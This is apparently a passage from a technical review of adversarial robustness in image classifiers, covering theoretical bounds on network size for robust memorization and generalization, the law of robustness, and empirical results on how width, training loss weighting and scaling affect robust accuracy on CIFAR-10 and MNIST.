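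*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) also uses projections and shows why preserving the distances between the training points is not enough. Suppose one point is at the origin and the other is at distance 1 along the first axis. A linear map that subtracts a large multiple of the second coordinate from the first keeps their images exactly 1 apart. But it also stretches the balls around the two points until they overlap, so that a small step from the origin along the second axis lands on the image of the other point.

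Kim and colleagues finish the construction differently depending on ρ:

| Range of ρ | For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072 | Parameters that suffice, besides the d input connections |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | Up to 0.00000007 | √n |
| 1/(5n√d) to 1/(5√d) | Up to 0.0036 | n · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2), with a small error |
| Above 1/(5√d) | Above 0.0036 | n · d² · ρ⁴ |

For the smallest ratios, the network projects the input to about log n dimensions, where a grid divides the space into numbered cells. It computes the number of the cell that contains the projected input, then looks up the label with the √n-parameter construction of Vardi and colleagues. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate the jump between cell numbers, and its output is unreliable in a thin band along each cell boundary. If the balls are small enough, the grid can be placed so that none of them touches these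 bands.

In the middle range, no single grid position works for every ball. Kim and colleagues therefore split the points into groups and shift the grid for each group, which leaves an arbitrarily small part of some balls with the wrong label. A random perturbation would almost never land in that part, but an attacker searches for such points. A network of the size given for the middle range is therefore guaranteed to withstand random noise, but not adversarial examples. The best count for an exact fit in this range is about n parameters, which Kim and colleagues calculated from the construction of Egosi and colleagues.

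Above ρ = 0.0036 the fit is exact again. The projection now keeps a multiple of ρ²d directions, and the network has roughly n layers with (ρ²d)² weights each. At ρ = 0.5 this is about 29 billion parameters, ignoring constants, or 12,500 times the 2.4 million that the lower bound requires. The bounds are therefore much tighter for width than for the total number of parameters. When n exceeds d, the required width is about ρ²d, up to logarithmic factors, but nobody knows whether a network needs so many layers of that width. In the published abstract, Kim and colleagues state that the parameter bounds also match, for every ρ, when d is comparable to n or larger. CIFAR-10 is outside that case because it has 16 training images for every input dimension.

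### When logarithmic width is enough

The title of *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* seems to contradict a minimum width of ρ²d. Egosi and colleagues studied how the achievable radius depends on width and n when the network is narrower than the input. In terms of ρ, they proved that a network of width m can robustly memorize every dataset if

ρ ≤ 0.15 · √((m − 6)/d) · n^(−2/(m − 6))

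and that it fails on some dataset if ρ exceeds 4,832 · n^(−2/m). In both conditions the power of n shrinks quickly when m is small. A network of fixed width can therefore withstand only perturbations that get smaller as the dataset grows, whereas a width proportional to log n keeps the tolerable ρ constant. Ordinary memorization is different, since the networks of Vardi and colleagues have width 12 for any n.

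The factor √((m − 6)/d) makes the two results consistent. With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, a width of 50 is enough for ρ up to about 0.011, where the ρ²d bound is below one unit. The two lower bounds differ a great deal at larger ratios. At ρ = 0.5, the condition of Egosi and colleagues rules out only widths below 3, while that of Kim and colleagues rules out all widths below 768. "Logarithmic" describes growth with the number of examples at a fixed input dimension, and for images the input dimension accounts for most of the required width.

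### The l∞ norm and image benchmarks

Image benchmarks mostly use l∞ budgets. For these, Kim and colleagues proved that the minimum first-layer width is still ρ² · min(n − 1, d) for ρ up to 1/2, but jumps to min(n − 1, d) above 1/2.

The axis points show why. If the first layer has fewer than d units, some nonzero direction z leaves all its sums unchanged. We can scale z so that its largest entry in absolute value, in position j, is 1/2. Then z differs from eⱼ by 1/2 in position j and by at most 1/2 everywhere else, so its l∞ distance from eⱼ is 1/2. If ρ is above 1/2, z is one of the differences that the first layer has to preserve, but the layer does not preserve it. The first layer therefore needs at least d units to rule out such a direction.

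The usual benchmarks fall on both sides of the jump, given the separations that Yang and colleagues measured. For CIFAR-10, ρ is about 0.29 and the bound is roughly 260 units, or 0.8 million first-layer weights. For the house-number dataset SVHN, ρ is about 0.66 and the bound is 3,072 units, equal to the input dimension, or 9.4 million weights. Raising the MNIST perturbation budget from 0.1 to 0.3 increases ρ from 0.27 to 0.81 and the minimum width from 58 to 784.

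These widths are needed for the hardest dataset with the same n, d and ρ, which need not resemble photographs. In MNIST, many pixels near the border are almost always black, and a first layer could ignore directions that barely help to separate the classes. For a particular dataset, the first layer only has to avoid merging two balls with different labels, and far fewer than ρ²d units may be enough.

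The parameter counts also assume dense layers, in which every unit has a separate weight for every input. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the image. With 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colour channels, it produces 16,384 outputs for a CIFAR-10 image from 432 weights, not counting biases. This meets a width requirement of 3,072 without the 9.4 million weights counted for a dense layer.

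Kim and colleagues' upper bounds do not cover these ratios. They extend the bounds to l∞ by enclosing each l∞ ball, which is a cube, in a Euclidean ball. In high dimensions the Euclidean ball is so much larger than the cube that the argument works only for ρ below 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. An earlier construction, from *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024), handles the cubes directly and works for every ρ below 1. Li and colleagues had needed ρ below 1/2.

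Yu and colleagues number the classes 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each training example xᵢ with label yᵢ, their network measures how far each pixel of the input x differs from the same pixel of xᵢ, subtracts the allowed ε, and adds up whatever is left over. If E is this total excess, the example's score is

yᵢ · (1 − E / (2(s − ε)))

Inside the cube around xᵢ, the excess is zero and the score equals yᵢ. At any point in the cube around a differently labelled example, at least one pixel differs from xᵢ by 2s − ε or more, so the excess is at least 2(s − ε) and the score is zero or negative. The network outputs the largest score, or zero if none is positive, and predicts the label nearest to that output. The prediction is therefore correct inside every training cube.

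The network is wide and extremely deep because it copies the whole input from layer to layer while comparing it with one training example after another. It has width 3d + 1, depth 2n + 1 and about 12nd nonzero weights. For CIFAR-10, that means a width of 9,217, a depth of 100,001 and 1.8 billion nonzero weights. Kim and colleagues also count zero entries, which makes the total grow as nd² instead of nd. The size of the weights grows without limit as ε approaches s, because the formula divides by s − ε. For two classes, Yu and colleagues give a second construction that avoids this growth but increases the number of weights by a factor of log d.

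They also proved a lower bound: for any width below d, there is a dataset of more than d points that no network of that width can robustly fit at some budget smaller than s. According to Kim and colleagues, the argument applied to ρ of 0.8 or more; they extended it down to 1/2 and removed the condition on n. Depth also matters. A network with a single hidden layer of n units can fit any ordinary dataset of n points, but Yu and colleagues showed that, with at least five classes, it cannot robustly fit all such datasets at every budget below s.

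### From a possible fit to a trained network

The network of Yu and colleagues is essentially a lookup table. For an image far from every training example, all the scores are negative and the output is zero. The label nearest to zero is class 1, so the network assigns the image to class 1 whatever it shows. Memorization bounds only concern the balls around the training examples. Li and colleagues found that robustness on new inputs requires, in the worst case, a network of size exponential in d.

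These proofs also don't involve any training. Yu and colleagues compute their network's weights directly from the training images in polynomial time, so finding a robust fit is easy for someone who can choose the architecture and set every weight. But they also proved that for a fixed network with one hidden layer of two units, deciding whether any weights robustly fit a given dataset is NP-hard. Fitting ordinary data with certain tiny networks is NP-hard too, so the result does not show that perturbations make the search harder. Yu and colleagues leave open whether it extends to architectures of realistic size.

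In practice the architecture is fixed before training, and gradient descent may not find a fit even when the network is wide enough to represent one. Egosi and colleagues leave open to what extent networks trained by standard methods can robustly memorize a dataset, and whether logarithmic width would still be enough for networks trained this way.

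## The size needed for smoothness and for robustness on new inputs

A network that fits every training ball may still be very steep elsewhere, and it may give wrong answers near inputs it has never seen. Robust memorization, preventing this steepness, and preventing these errors require enormously different numbers of parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied steepness. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data and the network, any function that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

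√(nd/p)

where p is the number of parameters. This leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise. The bound assumes inputs of length about 1, labels between −1 and 1, and l2 distances. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured it for networks with one hidden layer.

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the bound is about 18 at 500,000 parameters, 4 at 10 million and 1 at 150 million. A network with 150 million parameters has close to nd, or one for every number in the training images. Beyond that size the bound adds no constraint, because random inputs of length 1 are about 1.4 apart, and any function that goes from −1 to 1 over that distance has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4.

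### Why a small class of smooth functions cannot fit noise

The proof starts with a single function f, chosen before anyone looks at the data. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Isoperimetry, as Bubeck and Sellke use the word, states this precisely: if f has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most

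2 · exp(−d·t² / (2cL²))

where c is a constant of order 1 for Gaussian inputs or inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

Suppose each label is chosen at random, with 1 and −1 equally likely. The mean of f is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so f can output that label on only a small share of inputs. With d = 3,072 and c = 1, the share is at most 2% for L = 18, and about 10⁻⁶⁶⁷ for L = 1. Roughly half the training examples have that label, so the chance that f fits all of them is about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

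A network can represent many functions, and the chance that at least one of N functions fits is at most N times the chance for a single function. There are infinitely many possible networks, but if the weights are bounded, a finite grid of weight settings comes close to every one of them. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about p, up to a logarithmic factor. The chance of a fit is then about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

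Real labels are partly predictable, so Bubeck and Sellke split each label into its expected value given the input and a noise term zᵢ. They showed that if the training error is below the noise level by η, then the average of f(xᵢ)·zᵢ is almost certainly at least η/4. This means f has to correlate with the noise, so the argument about coin flips applies again.

A simple construction shows that the bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so cones of radius 1/2 centred on the training examples do not overlap. If the height of each cone equals the example's label, the resulting function fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Storing the d coordinates and the label of each example takes n(d + 1) numbers, or about 154 million. Projecting the inputs onto 200 dimensions first reduces this to 10 million,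 but it also shrinks the distances by a factor of about √(3,072/200) ≈ 4. The cones must therefore be about 4 times as steep, which agrees with the bound.

Training a large network and then compressing it doesn't avoid the limit. For a network with s nonzero weights, Bubeck and Sellke proved a bound in which s replaces p and the size of the original network appears only inside a logarithm.

### What each premise contributes

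The theorem requires some noise in the labels. If every label were the first coordinate of the input, a single linear unit would fit any number of examples with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The sharper version of the theorem multiplies √(nd/p) by η/σ, where σ² is the variance of the noise. For a perfect fit, η equals σ², so the factor is σ. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is mislabelled or inaccurate. If the labels were ±1 and 3.3% had the wrong sign, σ would be about 0.36, and the three figures for CIFAR-10 would fall from 18, 4 and 1 to about 6.3, 1.4 and 0.4. The bound does not apply to training that stops before it fits the noise.

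For real data, Bubeck and Sellke suggest interpreting σ² more loosely as the difficult part of the task, such as the error that good models still make, though they call this speculative. They also expect that a version of their result without noise would have to account for how the network learns as well as what it can represent.

The isoperimetry premise brings the input dimension d into the bound, and it is the hardest premise to check for images. Suppose the inputs lie on a unit sphere inside a 200-dimensional subspace. The cones then need only 50,000 × 201 ≈ 10 million parameters to keep their slope of 2, whereas inputs on the full sphere would force a slope of almost 8 at that size. This is consistent with the theorem, because such inputs satisfy isoperimetry in 3,072 dimensions only with c ≈ 15, and dividing d by c gives about 200. Bubeck and Sellke proved more generally that the law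 holds on certain curved surfaces, with the dimension of the surface in place of d.

Wu and colleagues assumed only that the inputs are bounded, not that they satisfy isoperimetry. Their bound for networks with bounded weights is √(n/p), which is 0.3 for CIFAR-10 at 500,000 parameters, too small to be informative. Their other bound, about n^(1/d), holds for functions of any size because more examples in the same space lie closer together. It is 1.004 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and would be about 3 with 10 dimensions, again ignoring constants.

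These results suggest very different sizes. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can robustly fit CIFAR-10 with a million parameters, far fewer than nd, and they conclude that p of order n may be enough. But a million is also 20n, so an effective dimension of about 20 would explain the fit equally well. Bubeck and Sellke used effective dimension to estimate that a good robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a set of about 14 million photographs. However, their estimate is for accuracy on new images, whereas Wu and colleagues were describing how well a model fits the training set.

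In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) weakened isoperimetry less drastically, requiring the probability of large deviations to decay only exponentially, whereas Bubeck and Sellke required faster, Gaussian decay. The rate √(nd/p) still holds, but only when p times its logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. Peter also proved that some limit of this kind is necessary. The result under the weaker assumption therefore does not cover networks with p close to nd when d is in the thousands.

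**Bounded weights.** A parameter with unlimited precision can hold unlimited information, as in the small memorizing networks of the previous section. Bubeck and Sellke used this to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that selects from a huge list of functions. The law fails for this network, because its Lipschitz constant is at most of order d^1.5, yet for up to 2^d/100 random examples some value of the parameter fits at least three quarters of the labels. The construction depends on a very complicated activation function, and they did not give a counterexample with ReLU units.

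Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the law holds up to one logarithmic factor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, even when their weights are large. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface. At a typical point of that surface no other unit bends, so the change of slope there measures how strongly the unit contributes. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot change slope by more than 2L, which limits every contribution, however large the original weights were. This limit allowed Shmalo to count functions instead of weight settings.

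### What the bound leaves open

The law sets a minimum steepness but does not guarantee that a large network will come close to it. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that this depends on the model. They studied a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values, so training changes only the output weights. They measured its sensitivity as the length of the input gradient at a new input, multiplied by the length of that input. For many common activation functions, this sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, no matter how many units the network has. That minimum rate is slow, since doubling the sensitivity would take 64 times as many examples.

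The proof requires inputs of high dimension relative to n and an activation function with a nonzero average slope, such as tanh but not x². In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with tanh were much more sensitive than networks with x². Bombari and colleagues also analysed the linear approximation that describes lazy training. With a symmetric activation function, this approximation reaches the minimum of √(nd/p), so it becomes smooth once p is well above nd.

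A network with a large Lipschitz constant may still be hard to attack, because the places where it is steep may be rare. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. For example, a classifier could be smooth and correct except for a narrow spike at every mislabelled training example. Its Lipschitz constant would be enormous, but an attacker could use the spikes only on images very close to one of them.

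Even at 500,000 parameters, the rough figure of 18 for the Lipschitz constant does not rule out robustness on CIFAR-10 at the usual l∞ budget of 8/255. Dividing the pixel values by √3,072 puts all possible images in a cube of diameter 1, and the budget then allows an l2 change of at most 0.031. Over that distance, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 18 changes by at most 0.56, which is too little to move an output from 1 to below 0. Peter's version of the theorem has explicit constants, which he did not try to optimize, and with them the bound at 500,000 parameters is below 0.04. The law is more informative about how steepness scales with n, d and p than about any particular benchmark.

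### Versions for classifiers and robust loss

Because a classifier outputs a label and not a number, it has no useful Lipschitz constant. Von Berg and colleagues replaced the constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability. They considered a finite class of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which corresponds roughly to a parameter count. If p is at least n and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a classifier that fits the training labels clearly better than any member of the class can fit new ones has a stability of at most about

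√(p/(nd))

or 1/√d, whichever is larger. This upper bound also assumes a connected input space and a mild regularity condition on the decision regions. At p = n and d = 3,072 the stability is at most about 0.018, and it can approach 1 only when p is close to nd. The result covers networks with step-like units, and its average over inputs avoids the problem of a few isolated spikes.

Capacity has little effect on the average distance to the boundary when a classifier assigns each label to about half of a single isoperimetric distribution. Concentration alone keeps that distance near 1/√d, however large the function class is. Capacity can make a larger difference when the inputs form separate clusters, such as one per label. Von Berg and colleagues state that their framework extends to such mixtures.

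Bubeck and Sellke had left the connection to robust error on new inputs as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took it up with squared loss. Suppose a function has Lipschitz constant L and fits the clean training data to η below the noise level. An attacker with budget ε can change its output by at most L·ε, so its robust training loss stays low if L·ε is small. Its loss on new data cannot fall below σ², because nobody can predict the noise. The gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is therefore at least

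σ² − (√(σ² − η) + L·ε)²

With σ² = 0.13, a perfect fit and L·ε = 0.06, the gap is at least 0.126, compared with at least 0.13 without an attack. The formula shows that ordinary overfitting to noise carries over to the robust loss of a smooth function, but it does not explain why the gap is so much wider under attack than on clean data. More and colleagues then combined the formula with a measure of how complex smooth functions can be and rederived Wu and colleagues' bound of n^(1/d). For functions with small loss, they report a bound that does depend on the perturbation budget.

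### When robustness on new inputs takes exponential size

The function made of cones fits noisy data smoothly, but it outputs zero away from the training examples, so it is not useful for new inputs. Classifying correctly throughout the balls around new inputs can require a vastly larger network. Li and colleagues proved this with an example in which ordinary classification is easy.

One construction places an input at every point of a grid with K positions along each of the first d − 1 coordinates. Each input has an arbitrary label, + or −, and its last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for + and slightly below 1/2 for −. The flat boundary where the last coordinate equals 1/2 separates the classes perfectly, and a standard algorithm can learn an accurate linear rule from a number of examples proportional to d.

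An attacker who can change the last coordinate by more than that slight amount defeats this rule. A robust classifier has to give the right label on the whole ball around each input, which includes the grid point at height exactly 1/2. It must therefore reproduce the pattern of labels on the grid itself. This is possible because neighbouring grid points are 1/K apart and their balls need not overlap, but the labels are arbitrary and there are K^(d−1) of them.

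Li and colleagues derived a bound on network size from this by counting labellings. If networks with M parameters could handle every pattern, one larger network with about M³ parameters could reproduce all of them. A network of that size can produce every labelling of at most about M⁶ points, so M has to be at least about K^((d−1)/6). The l∞ separation of 0.212 between the CIFAR-10 classes allows K = 4. With d = 3,072, the bound is then more than 10³⁰⁰ parameters. The growth remains exponential even if the network is allowed to fail on a small fixed share of the inputs. The result also holds for any kind of model if the number of points it can label in every possible way grows at most polynomially with its number of parameters.

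The flat boundary matters to the argument because Li and colleagues also proved that, if the classes only have to be some distance apart, even ordinary accuracy can require exponential size, which does not match experience with real networks. In the grid example, a tiny rule is accurate because it uses the last coordinate, a fragile feature. Only the robust rule is huge, because the only robust feature is the position on the grid, and its relation to the label has no regularity that a small network could use. A regular pattern, such as + on the left half of the grid and − on the right, would need hardly any parameters.

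It is therefore uncertain how far this result applies to images. Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is poor because practical models have limited expressive power. The theorem shows that a simple accurate rule does not guarantee a simple robust one, but it does not show that the robust features of photographs are as irregular as the labels on the grid.

Real images may also occupy only a small part of the input space. For data on a k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues proved that a size exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent, is enough for robust classification, and that exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case. Their lower bound is

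(2ε₀·√(d/k))^(−k/2)

where 2ε₀ is the l∞ distance between the classes. The quantity in brackets has to be below 1 for the bound to grow. With the separation and input dimension of CIFAR-10, this happens only if k is above about 138. For MNIST, k would have to be above about 426, whereas estimates of its intrinsic dimension are slightly above 10. At k = 10 the lower bound for MNIST has no force, while the upper bound exceeds 10²⁰ parameters even without the factor of log d. The theorems leave almost everything between these extremes open.

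These results are consistent with the law of robustness. The law gives a size below which a smooth fit to noisy training labels is impossible, and the cones achieve such a fit with about nd parameters. Li and colleagues' result holds without label noise, and it requires correct answers around inputs that the network never trained on. A network with about nd parameters can fit its training labels smoothly and still give wrong answers around new inputs.

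### Accurate on clean data, robust only on the training set

The grid also shows how a network can generalize well on clean data and still have no robustness outside the training set. Consider a classifier that uses the flat boundary except when an input is within the perturbation budget of a training example, in which case it outputs that example's label. This classifier gets every clean input right and withstands every attack on a training example. But it classifies new inputs with the flat boundary, so a tiny change to the last coordinate fools it.

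Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li (2023) proved a general version in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. If a network of moderate size can classify clean data accurately, then about nd extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to memorize the balls around the training points as well, while a classifier that is robust on new inputs may still need exponential size. This fits the usual pattern after adversarial training, where robust accuracy is high on training images and much lower on test images. The proof shows that a network can represent this pattern with relatively few extra parameters, but gradient descent might produce it for other reasons.

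### A shortage of examples

Too little data can have the same effect as too little capacity. In the grid example, even a network of unlimited size would have to guess the label at every grid point missing from the training set, which is almost all of them when there are 50,000 examples and 4³⁰⁷¹ grid points. The number of parameters and the number of examples would both have to be exponential in d. Similarly, Wu and colleagues proved that for some distributions, any method that returns a function with a fixed Lipschitz constant needs a number of examples exponential in d to predict new labels well.

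Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied a much simpler setting, in which the data form two Gaussian clouds with opposite centres and a small model is enough. They proved that learning to classify under l∞ attack can take about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues report that later work extended the result to other norms.

A calculation shows where the extra examples go. Let d = 3,072, let every coordinate of one centre be 1 or −1, and let the other centre be its negative. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each coordinate. The simplest learner averages the training examples, after reversing the sign of those from the second cloud, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier:

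| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an l∞ attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% | about 1.5% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | about 99.85% |

With one training example, each weight is the true value plus noise four times as large. On clean inputs the errors in the 3,072 weights mostly cancel, but an l∞ attack makes them add up. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise enough for the true values to determine the classification even under attack. The classifier has 3,072 weights in both rows, so the entire improvement comes from the additional data.

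More capacity would not help in this example. In the grid example, more data would not be enough unless the network could also represent the pattern. A large gap between robust training and test accuracy can result from too few parameters or too few examples, so the gap alone is not enough to tell which a network needs.

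## How measured robustness changes with model size

The bounds on network size apply to the hardest possible datasets and don't account for training. To measure the effect of size in practice, researchers train networks of different sizes and attack them. Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017. On MNIST, they started with a convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers, roughly quadrupling the number of weights between layers each time. On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network of normal width with one whose layers were ten times as wide. They trained each network separately on natural, FGSM and PGD examples, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

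The smallest MNIST networks could learn to classify clean digits, but after training on PGD examples they gave every image the same label. Such a network gets one digit in ten right, and no perturbation can change its answer. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a small network has to sacrifice accuracy to gain any robustness. Their experiment leaves open whether better weights existed that gradient descent failed to find. Doubling the layer sizes four times gives a network with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units. After PGD training, this network correctly classified 98.8% of clean test digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which was 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starting points. After natural training, the same architecture correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits but only 6.4% under FGSM.

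The CIFAR-10 results separate the effect of width on fitting from its effect on new images. Each cell gives the value at normal width, then at tenfold width:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Loss on the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 92.7% → 95.2% | 0.8% → 3.5% | 0.0036 → 0.0037 |
| FGSM | 87.4% → 90.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0115 → 0.0056 |
| PGD | 79.4% → 87.3% | 43.7% → 45.8% | 1.11 → 0.022 |

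Increasing width alone made the naturally trained network slightly more robust, mostly against one-step attacks and small budgets, but PGD still fooled it almost every time. FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD at either width. At smaller budgets, however, FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD, and Mądry and colleagues considered it a reasonable attack to train on.

In the bottom row, the training loss falls fiftyfold, from 1.11 for the normal network to 0.022 for the wide one. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 33% and 98% for the correct label of a perturbed training image. The wide network therefore fitted the perturbed training images almost completely, while the normal one was far from doing so. On perturbed test images, however, the wide network's accuracy was only 2.1 percentage points higher. These figures strongly support the claim that fitting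 perturbed examples takes capacity, but they are weak evidence that capacity limited robustness on new images.

Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks are harder to fool with perturbations computed on a different network. The wide PGD-trained network's accuracy was 45.8% under direct PGD attack, 64.2% with perturbations from an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, close to its clean accuracy, with perturbations from a naturally trained copy.

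### Width and the penalty for instability

Wide networks became the usual choice for adversarial training, and Boxi Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, examined which part of robustness the width improves. A network is robust on an image if it classifies the image correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. Wu and colleagues call the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the answer is correct, perturbation stability. They wrote the training loss in the same two parts:

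clean loss + λ · (loss at the worst perturbation − clean loss)

Setting λ = 1 gives the robust loss of Mądry and colleagues, and λ = 1/2 gives the equal mixture of clean and adversarial loss that Goodfellow and colleagues used. TRADES replaces the bracketed term with a measure of how much the adversarial perturbation changes the output, and its inventors recommended λ = 6.

Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets, residual networks with an adjustable width factor, on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. They measured robust accuracy and stability with 20 steps of PGD. Each cell gives the results for width factors 1, 5 and 10:

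| λ | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.8 / 54.5 / 54.2 | 76.3 / 84.4 / 84.9 | 69.3 / 68.3 / 67.3 |
| 9 | 48.0 / 55.3 / 55.3 | 73.8 / 82.8 / 84.1 | 71.9 / 70.7 / 69.1 |
| 12 | 47.9 / 55.6 / 56.0 | 72.3 / 81.6 / 83.6 | 73.3 / 72.0 / 70.2 |
| 18 | 47.0 / 55.4 / 56.4 | 70.1 / 80.0 / 82.2 | 74.6 / 73.8 / 72.0 |

In every row, wider networks are more accurate on clean images but less stable. At λ = 6, the widest network is two points less stable than the narrowest, yet its robust accuracy is six points higher because 81% of its stable answers are correct, compared with 69% for the narrowest.

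The choice of λ can therefore reverse a comparison between widths. Increasing the width from 5 to 10 appears to lower robust accuracy by 0.3 points at λ = 6 and raise it by 1 point at λ = 18. Researchers had often tuned λ on a small network and reused it for large ones, which puts the large ones at a disadvantage. The best values in this experiment were 9, 12 and 18 for the three widths. At those settings, stability is almost the same for all three (71.9%, 72.0% and 72.0%), while clean accuracy rises with width, from 73.8% to 81.6% and 82.2%.

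The effect was larger with the loss function of Mądry and colleagues. At λ = 1, width 10 was 0.8 points worse than width 5, but at λ = 2 it was 1.7 points better. Wu and colleagues tried no larger λ with this loss, so the best λ for the widest network may be above 2.

The apparent harm from width also depends on the attack. In the same study, three other attacks found the width-10 network more robust than the width-5 one even at λ = 6:

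- 54.0% against 53.1% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss;
- 52.7% against 52.1% under FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation;
- 57.6% against 56.8% under Square, a random search that needs no gradients.

The evidence that extra width lowers robust accuracy is therefore weak. The case for retuning λ is stronger, since raising it from 6 to 18 improved the widest network's accuracy under all four attacks, by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

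Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to steepness. The largest loss gradient they measured near each image during the attack was generally larger in wider networks. They also proved that the input gradient is at most of order √(width × depth) for networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not prove that wider networks are steeper, so the explanation depends on the measurements.

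Trying six values of λ on the widest network took 192 GPU hours. To reduce this time, Wu and colleagues tuned λ on a thin network, recorded the ratio between the two parts of the loss, and adjusted λ while training wide networks to keep that ratio. For width 10, λ settled at 16.4, and the network reached the same robust accuracy in 50 hours. When they then added unlabelled images to the training set, doubling the width of a 28-layer network raised robust accuracy from 60.0% to 61.8% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

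### Which layers hold the capacity

A WideResNet processes an image in three stages. At each new stage, the image shrinks and the number of filters usually doubles. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, has 160, 320 and 640 filters. A layer in the last stage then has 16 times as many weights as one in the first, and if the stages are equally deep, the last one contains about three quarters of the weights.

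*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes experiments that reduced the depth or width of one stage at a time. Removing capacity from the last stage eased the trade-off between capacity and the Lipschitz constant, but removing it from earlier stages did not do so effectively. The paper's rearranged 34-layer network was more robust than an ordinary one of width 12 under every adversarial training method used. It was also more robust to perturbations computed on a separate, naturally trained network.

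*RobArch* (2023) reports a similar pattern in four-stage networks. In the most robust arrangement, depth increased over the first three stages and dropped sharply in the last (5, 8, 13 and 1). Networks with five or six stages were less robust than those with three or four. Combining the settings that each worked best alone did not produce the best network, which suggests that such rules may not carry over to other designs.

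Part of the benefit from a smaller last stage could have the same cause as the effects of λ. If the penalty for instability stays fixed while the network shrinks, the smaller network may suit that penalty better. But the difference between stages is hard to explain this way alone. Two networks with the same number of parameters can evidently differ in robustness because of where those parameters are, so a plot of robustness against parameter count mixes the effects of size and layout.

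### Scaling the network, the data and the compute

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied network size and training data together. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, which generative models had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once. To the results they fitted the formula

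loss = A / pᵃ + B / nᵇ + E

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of images, and E the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Enlarging the network reduces only the first term, so it achieves little once the second term dominates. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by how closely their statistics match those of real images.

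They also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget between network size and the number of training images. With images from one of the better generators, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.56 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.43, so ten times the compute calls for 3.6 times the parameters and 2.7 times the images. Additional images from the worst generator helped less, so the powers were 0.73 and 0.27, which means 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the images for the same increase in compute.

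Using these estimates, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network to 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. This was the best published result in 2024, three points above the previous best. Mądry and colleagues had measured their 45.8% with 20 steps of PGD, a weaker test, so the progress since 2017 is larger than the difference between the two numbers. Much of that progress came from data. The record network trained on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Size mattered less than earlier records had suggested. A network a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same compute, scored a point higher.

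Continuing in this way would require an enormous amount of computation. According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take 25,000 of the fastest GPUs about 3,000 years.

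People do not reach 100% on these images either. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify perturbed images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of all perturbed test images no longer fit their original label. One was originally an image of a horse, but people no longer accepted that label after the attack. If all these images are among the 26% that the network gets wrong, then people would also reject the official label for more than a third of the images that benchmarks count as the network's errors.

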